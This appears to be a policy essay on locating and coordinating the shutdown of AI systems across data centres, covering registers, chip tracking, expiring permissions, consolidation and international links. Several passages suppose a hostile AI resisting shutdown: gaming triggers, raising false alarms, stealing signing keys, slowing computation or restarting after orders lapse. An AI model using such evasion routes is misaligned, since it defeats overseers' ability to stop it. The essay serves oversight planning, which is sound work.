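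Finland's government proposed a more useful register in October 2026. It would cover sites with at least 0.5 MW of computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026), operators would have to report who controls the site, its intended use, its backup power, and the countries from which staff administer it remotely. The last item is especially relevant to a shutdown because the person who can stop the machines may not be in Finland. The items Legal 500 lists do not include the number of chips or their models.

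The Finnish register could also be out of date, because operators would have 60 days to report a change of owner or operator. In an emergency, the authorities might call a company that had already sold the site. The agency in charge could fine an operator that ignored an order to register, but Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026) notes that the agency could not inspect a building or suspend its operation. If parliament approves the law, it will take effect on 1 April 2027.

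Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual type of AI chip, they import. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan in November 2026 and said the government needed to know who was behind each site. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved projects were already operating. The duty would cover only chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so a system running on Chinese chips would not show up in the disclosures.

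The EU AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training passes the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, Ansari (2026) points out that such rules rely on figures companies report about themselves. Ansari found that none of the governments examined had an independent technical means of checking these figures.

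The contact is the easiest of the six facts to collect, but also the easiest to get wrong. A telephone number in a cyber-security register may lead to a press office or a compliance lawyer. Regular emergency exercises, such as those in Alex Sobel's British amendment, would at least expose a wrong number.

### Why compute seemed easy to oversee

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is older than the present concern about shutdowns. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave it its best-known form. They argued that compute has four properties that make it easier to oversee than data, algorithms or finished models:

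- it is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power;
- it is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip from someone, which is much harder with a file;
- it is quantifiable, because people can measure and report how much processing a chip can do;
- it comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies dominate key steps.

The same researchers wrote in a summary for Lawfare that nobody could acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips needed for advanced training without attracting attention.

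Smaller sites mainly weaken the first property. A campus that draws 1,000 MW is visible from space and appears in its utility's plans, while a 10 MW site looks much like any other warehouse with cooling equipment. Smaller sites also make compute harder to quantify. Each building's capacity is as easy to measure as before, but someone has to work out which buildings to count together. The other two properties hardly change. A hundred small sites need about as many chips as one large site with the same capacity, and the chips have to come from the same manufacturers. Kryś and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that export controls on chips will remain relevant even if training spreads out.

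### What a threshold should count

Rules on compute start at a threshold because governments don't want a report on every computer. A training threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train one model, as in the EU AI Act. A site threshold is based on the capacity in one place, such as the 0.5 MW in the Finnish bill. A total threshold covers all the compute that one company owns or uses, wherever it is.

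The choice between a site threshold and a total threshold matters most for companies with many small sites. Suppose the site threshold is 25 MW and the total threshold is 100 MW. Company A owns one 30 MW site, Company B owns 40 sites of 10 MW each, and Company C owns no sites but rents 10 MW from each of 40 operators.

| Company | Total compute | Above the site threshold? | Above a threshold on total owned? | Above a threshold on total used? |
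|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 MW | Yes | No | No |
| B | 400 MW | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 400 MW | No | No | Yes |

The site threshold covers the smallest of the three companies and misses the two that have more than 13 times as much compute. Lowering it to 0.5 MW would cover every building, but it would also cover hospitals and banks that own no AI chips. A threshold on a company's total across all its sites avoids this. For a shutdown, though, the rule would also have to require company B to list all 40 sites once its total passed 100 MW, because an authority would need the addresses as well as the total.

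To apply a total threshold, the authority also has to know who controls each site. If company B holds its buildings through 40 subsidiaries, the authority has to trace them to the same parent. Finland's bill addresses a small part of this by counting the buildings of one project together.

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That would be about 1 MW of equipment. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, including sites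 that balance work between them or replicate data as a unified whole. A regulator listing sites for a shutdown could use this definition, because failover can move a harmful system between linked sites.

### Why training thresholds don't locate a running model

An authority can use a training threshold to identify a powerful model, but learns little from it about where the model runs afterwards. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights therefore reaches 10²⁵ calculations after about 17 trillion tokens, which would take 3,000 H100s about 100 days. The finished weights take up about 200 gigabytes and fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s.

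A popular service would need many servers, which are easier to find. But an agent that does harm without serving the public might need only one server, and the notice its developer sent to the Commission would not help anyone find the building that houses it.

Training thresholds also miss some capable models. Ansari cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to improve a model that don't count towards its original training compute, such as letting it learn from a larger model or giving it more computing time for each answer. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies, but raising it means missing small models, which keep getting better.

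Those are good reasons not to treat a threshold as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to abolish it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a training threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold. As part of that scrutiny, an authority preparing for a shutdown could ask the developer to say where it serves the model and to report any changes.

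### Splitting a training run, and how to detect it

Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could avoid oversight by spreading large-scale training across separate pools of hardware that escape registration and monitoring, so regulators need rules for detecting this. He recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and thresholds for both the memory and the compute of a chip cluster.

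Whistleblowing works because a large project needs many people, and engineers, electricians and accountants might each notice that several supposedly separate sites have the same purpose. California's 2025 law on large AI developers protects some employees who report serious dangers. A law that also covered the staff of data-centre operators would protect more of the people who know where the machines are, though many of them would not know what the machines were doing.

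Investigators could use forensic accounting to look for chips that a company hasn't declared. A company can divide its chips among many buildings, but it still has to pay for them, and large purchases leave records such as invoices, loan agreements, insurance policies and customs papers. Investigators could compare these with what the company has declared. This takes weeks or months, so it can help complete a register in advance but is no use on the day of an emergency.

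Adding a memory threshold to one based on processing speed would presumably catch clusters that are fairly slow but can still hold a large model. During training, a cluster has to store the model's weights and several other numbers for each weight, so its memory limits the size of the model it can easily train.

Chip tracking is the only one of the four that could produce a list of addresses fairly directly. In the version Ansari describes, each advanced chip would have a unique identifier, and a registry would record its movements from factory to data centre to destruction. He considers such a registry achievable with ordinary engineering. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips as of 2023, so the registry would have few starting points to cover. Adding the millions of chips already sold would be much harder.

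### Checks on customers

Know-your-customer rules require banks to establish who their customers are, and cloud companies could do the same for anyone who rents a large number of chips. Cloud companies already hold much of the necessary information, because they bill by the hour and monitor their machines for faults and fraud. According to Ansari, they record chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic.

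Lawmakers have been slower to require the checks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 1047, which was vetoed, would have required checks on the largest customers. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on such schemes was too slow to address the risk of someone dividing a training run among several cloud companies.

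The November 2026 export rule has brought customer checks back, but for a narrower purpose. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting compute in third countries. Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to owners in China or other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they must also keep records of the answers, and that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

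This could give officials a much better picture of who uses American chips abroad, but it has two gaps for a shutdown. Many of the records will be in suppliers' files, so officials would have to ask for them during the emergency. The question is also about who owns the customer, so a harmful agent run by a French or American firm would not be flagged.

A government may know little about who uses its country's data centres before it asks. When The Straits Times' report appeared, Johari's ministry in Malaysia had no details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the compute. The tenant may be a cloud company that rents to others, in which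 case the operator can cut the power but has no direct contract with the harmful system's owner.

Customers can also divide their work among providers, so each sees only a part. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for each cloud company to keep a running total of every customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when that total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. The company would not need to read the customer's data or code. But a customer with five providers could stay below the warning level at each, unless the providers shared their totals.

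Software can help by recognising the kind of work a cluster is doing. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when training spreads across providers. Distinguishing training from other work is also a different task from recognising a particular model in service.

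### Checking where chips are

A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a secret key that no other chip has. The server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server.

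Timing how quickly a chip answers a server is a good way to detect smuggling. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be in China. But it could be in any of the data centres in Singapore or nearby parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the police couldn't tell from this check alone which one to search. Combining measurements from several servers narrows the area. Brass and Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for a worldwide system, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

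The industry has disagreed in public about whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, which is better evidence of feasibility than either statement.

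The bill had not become law by early December 2026, though its chances had improved. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Checking location by signal is one permitted mechanism. A draft text from the House Rules Committee (2025) also lists periodic audits at the customer's site and, for US-headquartered companies, certificates that all the chips are accounted for.

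The weaker options would give an authority less reliable information. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal training objects that the Act requires "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could meet it by choosing unannounced visits or location signals in its detailed rules.

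The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, which is its main limit for a shutdown. Most AI computing power is in the United States, and chips that stay there would not need a location-tracking mechanism. That mechanism would also show only where a chip is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, stresses that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. Chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission are a separate proposal.

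The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location checks to chips could give attackers a new way in. The concern is reasonable, since any software that responds to outside requests can contain faults, but how serious the risk is depends on the design. A program that only signs a short message is less useful to an attacker than one that can change how the chip works.

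Location checks also fail at an isolated site, because a chip with no outside connection can't respond. A chip that is switched off can't respond either, so an authority that counted unresponsive chips as stopped could miss a site that was still computing.

### What electricity records can add

Utilities meter every site on the grid, so their records are the most complete guide to where large amounts of computing might be. A list of customers that draw more than 5 MW around the clock would include most large data centres, along with factories and refrigerated warehouses. Investigators can also look for undeclared sites in infrared images, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

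Electricity records are much worse at showing what a site contains. A site drawing 10 MW could hold nearly 8,000 H100s, fewer of a newer chip that draws more power, or no AI chips if it hosts ordinary websites. According to The Vanguard USA, Tom's Hardware considered it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. The records can still be checked against chip imports. If a company has imported 8,000 chips for a site that uses 2 MW, most of them are switched off or somewhere else.

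Ansari warns that power records can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would lead to false alarms. Power records can also miss fairly small AI workloads. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kW, which is less than a third of the Finnish threshold. In a colocation building, one utility meter may cover dozens of tenants, and a site that generates all its own power has no utility meter.

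Electricity records are therefore most useful when combined with the other sources. A utility could flag a large new customer, a chip registry could show whether AI chips went there, and the operator could name the tenants. Physical inspection, which Ansari considers possible today, could resolve any discrepancies. Inspectors can't visit every site often, but they could concentrate on the ones where the records don't match.

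### The objection that AI is just computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the premise of all these registers. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that "AI" is a misleading name for a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. His *It's just distributed computing* describes AI as a general function of that system, present in primitive forms since the 1950s. If Mueller is right, an authority has no separate thing called AI to count. Controlling AI would mean controlling computing in general, which no government could do without interfering enormously in ordinary life.

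The usual reply is that an authority would only need to oversee the specialised chips that the largest models require in great numbers. Few companies make those chips, and few own many of them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for leading models, even when they spread it over several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases however many buildings the chips went to. Heim and Pilz also doubt that anyone could build a large network in secret, because the sites would still be big and the cables between them would require visible construction.

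This answer is convincing for a system that serves millions of people or needs a large training run. Keeping a register of a dozen owners and all their sites is an ordinary administrative task, and the register would cover most of the compute such a system could use. Mueller's objection is stronger for a model that runs on a few office computers, like the ones at EPFL, because no workable threshold would separate those machines from everyone else's.

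The reply may also weaken with time. Methods that exchange data less often need less cable, and Transformer notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is easier to spread over distant sites. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate that meters built into the chips, one of the least mature controls, would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, more countries may have learned to make advanced chips, and production may be too dispersed for a few governments to require the meters.

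## Arrangements that would make a coordinated shutdown workable, and their costs

An authority with a complete register of sites would still have to get all of them to stop in time. Four arrangements could help, each by addressing a different obstacle.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it reduces | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders agreed in advance | Time lost in deciding and in finding the right people | Companies could start now |
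| Permission that expires | Lost messages, refusals and unlisted sites | Ordinary engineering for online services, early research for chips |
| Fewer, monitored sites | Too many places to reach | Mostly feasible, but without political support |
| Links between governments | Sites outside an authority's jurisdiction | US–China channel announced in September 2026 |

### Orders agreed in advance

A shutdown agreement made in advance would settle who may give the order, what evidence is enough, whom to call at each site, and how each site proves it has stopped. In the earlier example with a 138-minute deadline, an hour of discussion cut the chance of stopping all ten sites from 90% to 46%. The agreement could save most of that hour, and it would give each operator a reason to expect the others to stop.

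The main thing missing is an agreed trigger. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and no consistent approach across companies' published safety frameworks. They recommend that developers write down how a warning is passed up to people who can act on it, and rehearse the process regularly.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two kinds of response, circuit-breakers and escalation. A circuit-breaker is automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. It suits accidents, such as AI agents that react to each other faster than people can follow, because breaking the connection between them ends the trouble. Escalation suits a system that works against its overseers. People authorise each step, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or power, and keep it in force until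 they have verified that the threat is gone. If a circuit-breaker is compromised, Gruetzemacher wants it to disconnect the system by default.

Automatic stops can also be triggered by mistake. Suppose 50 operators each have a false alarm once every ten years, and any one alarm stops all 50. There would be five needless shutdowns a year. If the rule required alarms from two operators within an hour, independent false alarms would cause a shutdown only about once in 350 years. However, the response would be slower when only one operator can see the danger, and the rule would give little protection if all the operators used the same faulty alarm software.

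Shared warning levels could help operators agree on the evidence. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a scale from 0 to 5 in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. At level 1, signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown appear only in research. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in real use, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work, so a shutdown order issued only then would probably come too late. Because the scale mostly describes how widespread the warning signs are, it is better suited to deciding when staff should be on call than whether to stop a particular system.

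Drills would show whether the plan works. ControlAI proposes a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't take part. Ten minutes a year is a small loss of service compared with the almost nine hours of annual outage that a promise of 99.9% availability already allows. But large models take time to load, so each interruption would last longer than five minutes. A sudden drop in demand at many data centres could also disturb the grid. Operators could practise region by region first and warn the power stations.

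A useful drill would also check that nothing kept running. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last version of its model in July 2026, and a rehearsal might have revealed that its list was incomplete. Each site could confirm a stop with both a report from an engineer in the building and a reading from an electricity meter that the AI system cannot alter. Requiring both would make a false confirmation much harder to produce.

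Exercises so far have tested people's decisions more than the means of shutting systems down. *Infinite Potential*, by the RAND researchers Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of a crisis exercise in which a simulated committee of senior US security officials recommended a response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two exercises that exposed a gap in knowledge about what losing control of an AI system would mean. Such exercises can prepare leaders to order a shutdown, but they don't show whether a data centre could carry it out.

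The most serious objection to fixed rules is that a hostile system might learn the triggers and stay just below them, or set off false alarms until staff stopped trusting the alarms. Operators can partly address this by keeping some triggers secret and letting a named person order a stop when no trigger has been met. They would still have to work out what kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how. A cautious rule would be to stop the system quickly and automatically, then keep it off if investigators find signs of deliberate resistance.

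### Permission that expires

A shutdown order normally has to reach every site, and a site that misses it keeps running. With expiring permissions, each machine may run only for a limited time and stops unless it receives a new permission, so a lost message stops the machine.

In one chip design that Ansari reviews, renewal works as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
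2. The authority signs a permission for that number with a secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds to its allowance. An old permission won't work again, because the number is different each time.
4. The allowance falls as the chip computes. At zero, circuits spread across the chip stop working properly, and the chip becomes useless until it gets a new permission.

Chips that needed regularly renewed permission to run would remove much of the coordination problem. The authority would only have to stop renewing permission, rather than find every building, persuade every operator and wait for confirmations. Unlisted sites would stop too, if their chips had the mechanism. A surviving copy of the system could not restart a stopped site, because the chips there would lack permission.

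How long a permission lasts determines both how quickly a stop takes effect and how long a fault in the renewal service can last before it does damage. The table assumes one million chips that run continuously and request a new permission halfway through the current one.

| | One-hour permission | One-week permission |
|---|---|---|
| Time between renewals | 30 minutes | 3.5 days |
| Longest renewal fault that stops no chips | 30 minutes | 3.5 days |
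| Time until the last chip stops after the authority ends renewal | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Renewals the authority must handle | About 560 per second | About 3 per second |

If the chips' permission to run lasted one hour, they would all stop well within the 138-minute deadline. A one-week permission would miss the deadline, but technicians could spend a whole weekend repairing the renewal service without interrupting a hospital. One compromise is to use both, with an hourly permission in the software of a high-risk service and a weekly one in the chips as a backup. If the software permission lapsed by mistake, the authority could waive it for a hospital and still keep the weekly limit on the chips.

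If an allowance counts calculations, a harmful system could also keep running longer by slowing down. A chip running at a tenth of its normal speed would take ten hours to use up an hour's allowance. A secure clock inside the chip would prevent this, but someone might tamper with it.

Expired permissions have caused large accidental outages. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson's software left the British network O2, which had about 32 million users, without mobile data for most of a day. Longer permissions are not necessarily safer, because staff can easily forget a renewal that is due once in several years. Hourly renewal has to be automatic, and staff would notice a fault quickly.

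Anyone who stole the signing key could issue valid permissions, and a harmful system that had the key could keep itself running after the authority had tried to stop it. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government agencies. Replacing a stolen key might be especially hard in the design described above, because the manufacturer builds the matching public key into the chip's permanent memory.

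Several parties could share the power to renew, so that nobody could renew with a single stolen key. Suppose each of five governments is unavailable for 1% of renewals. If all five must sign, about one attempt in 20 fails, and any government can shut down the chips by refusing. If any three signatures are enough, about one attempt in 100,000 fails, three governments must refuse to force a shutdown, and a thief needs three keys. Ansari calls shared control of this kind speculative for training runs, since nobody has built a prototype and designers have not settled what happens when a party doesn't respond.

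Online services could adopt expiring permission much sooner, because many already use passwords or tokens that last an hour or less. For chips, Ansari considers the off-switch technically plausible but says it still needs research. One variant would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance, and there is a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold chips with features that customers pay to unlock. An attacker with physical access to the chip is harder to defend against. They might disturb its voltage to make it skip the check, or measure its power use to extract a secret. These attacks are difficult to repeat on thousands of chips, but a fault inserted at the factory could affect all of them.

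Political resistance may be harder to overcome than the engineering problems. Most advanced chips come from companies in a few countries, and an importing country would give those countries the ability to switch off its computers. Shared signing solves this problem only if the importing country, or others it trusts, hold enough of the keys.

### Fewer sites, under monitoring

Governments could also reduce the number of sites they would have to reach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would do this by gathering chips together (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans, which the institute argues could cause human extinction. The researchers note that gathering the chips together would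 also make them easier to disable.

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to list these clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Inspectors might need to be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

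Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. If governments still had too many sites to monitor, they could require further consolidation. The draft also allows inspectors, cameras and remote deactivation of chips.

If each site has a 99% chance of being shut down successfully, as assumed earlier, consolidating 50 sites into ten raises the chance of a complete shutdown from 61% to 90%. The gain is smaller if one control plane already manages all 50 sites. Consolidation therefore helps most with clusters that belong to many different owners. The owners would keep control of their software, but the staff of the shared building could cut the power to all of their machines.

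Small clusters would remain a problem. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 could become quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 chips is also based on training, since a prohibited training run on that many chips would take about two years. But a harmful agent might need only eight H100s, so it could run legally outside any declared facility. They suggest the limit might have to fall to eight, which would still allow an eight-chip server.

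Consolidation also conflicts with the reason for spreading data centres out. If the grid can't supply a few sites with enough power, governments would have to build new lines or accept less computing. A fire, attack or grid fault at one of the remaining sites would affect more users.

The objection that the treaty would help authoritarian governments is harder to answer. A state that knows where all the chips are, monitors their use and keeps track of AI researchers could use the same powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers, transparency and supervision by several countries. Their reply is persuasive to readers who think superintelligence is near and that one group could control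 it, but it is a much weaker justification for using such a system to deal with rare accidents and ordinary misuse.

Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Consolidation might only be temporary, though, because secure controls inside chips would let governments monitor chips at many sites without moving them. Scher and colleagues estimate that these controls would take another two to five years to develop, and are optimistic that technicians could then retrofit existing chips in one or two years if someone had kept track of them.

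### Links between governments

If some of the sites are abroad, another government may have to order their shutdown. A communication link between the two governments helps the one raising the alarm explain what it has found, and helps the other pass the warning to the right operator. The link needs staff at both ends who understand AI systems and can reach the operators at any hour, since a head of state is unlikely to know which data centre to call.

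The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to regular talks, which the United States calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides will need to agree on what counts as an incident, and a communication channel doesn't by itself oblige either government to switch anything off.

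China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This suggests that Chinese officials would take a grave warning seriously, although it doesn't show how quickly they could stop a data centre.

ControlAI compares an international off-switch to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators still test every hour. Testing can confirm that a line works, but the other side may still not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government could likewise decline a call warning it about an AI system if relations were bad at the time.

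Governments also have good reason to distrust the warning itself. A rival could invent an emergency to make them switch off valuable systems, or use the inquiry to learn where their data centres are. Sending a true warning is risky too, because it reveals that the sending government or one of its companies has lost control of a system. Technical evidence can reduce the suspicion. Two governments could compare traces of an attack, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July, without revealing a model's weights or the layout of a site.

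Governments could also agree on matching actions, such as each pausing the same model at its own sites for six hours while experts examine the evidence. No government would gain much from raising a false alarm, because its own copies would stop too. This works less well if only one country uses the model. Gruetzemacher recommends agreed procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, but says his paper barely discusses international coordination. He writes that without cooperation, stopping a widely distributed system could require violating another country's sovereignty.

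### The costs of central control

Most of these arrangements give someone more power to stop computers that other people rely on, and that person might be wrong. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. An off-switch that reaches every AI service could likewise do damage much faster than anyone could undo it.

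An attacker could cause such a shutdown on purpose, and so could the people who legally control the switch. Island Problem's *Centralized Off-Switch*, an anonymous essay that favours a global switch, accepts that a company or country might get into the system and turn off its competitors' data centres. A government might also cut off a newspaper or an opposition party and call it a safety measure. Ansari adds that established AI companies could influence the regulator to deny smaller rivals computing power.

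The harm from a wrongful shutdown depends on what people use the service for. A hospital can go a day without AI that drafts letters, but not without AI that monitors patients' heart rhythms. Gruetzemacher proposes shutting down major infrastructure only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the shutdown would cause. A hospital could reduce the damage from a shutdown with a tested fallback, such as staff who can do the work themselves or a different model on its own machines. Exempting hospitals from the shutdown order would protect them more directly, but a hostile system might survive on the exempt machines.

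Supporters of spreading computing across many sites argue, with good reason, that central control is itself a danger. When lightning, fire or war disables one site, the others can keep essential services running. A country with its own data centres and models can't lose them through a foreign government's decision, which is how British users lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. And if many organisations can run capable AI, no single company or government can decide who may use it.

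The argument is strongest when the people who can order a shutdown are the threat. If a government used AI to suppress its citizens, they would be safer with systems that the government could not turn off. Independent systems can also help in an ordinary emergency, as Hugging Face's investigators found when they had to rely on an open model running on the company's own machines. Using several different models also makes it less likely that one fault will affect every service.

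A company that spreads its machines across ten sites can survive a fire at one and still stop its model at all ten with a single command. Resilience against accidents therefore requires several sites but not several independent owners, which largely answers the first argument for spreading computing.

No arrangement can give every country a veto and also guarantee that all the machines will stop. To protect national autonomy, each country could hold the keys for the machines on its own territory and agree in advance when to use them. Other countries could not then shut down its machines, but every additional key-holder is another party that might refuse or respond too slowly. Requiring only three of five governments to agree would make a shutdown more reliable, but a country could be outvoted about its own machines.

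The fear of concentrated power is the hardest objection to answer, because a switch that works against an uncooperative operator can also be used against a dissident. Designers can narrow this power without removing it. A shutdown order could cover one model instead of all AI computing, require approval from two independent bodies, and lapse after three days unless a court extends it. A public record and compensation for wrongful shutdowns would help deter misuse. But a hostile system could restart when an order lapsed, so the court would need the power to keep an order against such a system in force until investigators had dealt with every copy.

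These limits favour starting with the least intrusive measures. A company can rehearse shutting down its own model across all its sites without giving anyone new power over other people's computers. Requiring a few high-risk services to renew their permission to run would go further, and customers could move to another service if a renewal failed. A switch built into every advanced chip would reach many of the sites that the other measures miss, but a mistake, a stolen key or an abusive government could then affect almost everyone who uses AI.
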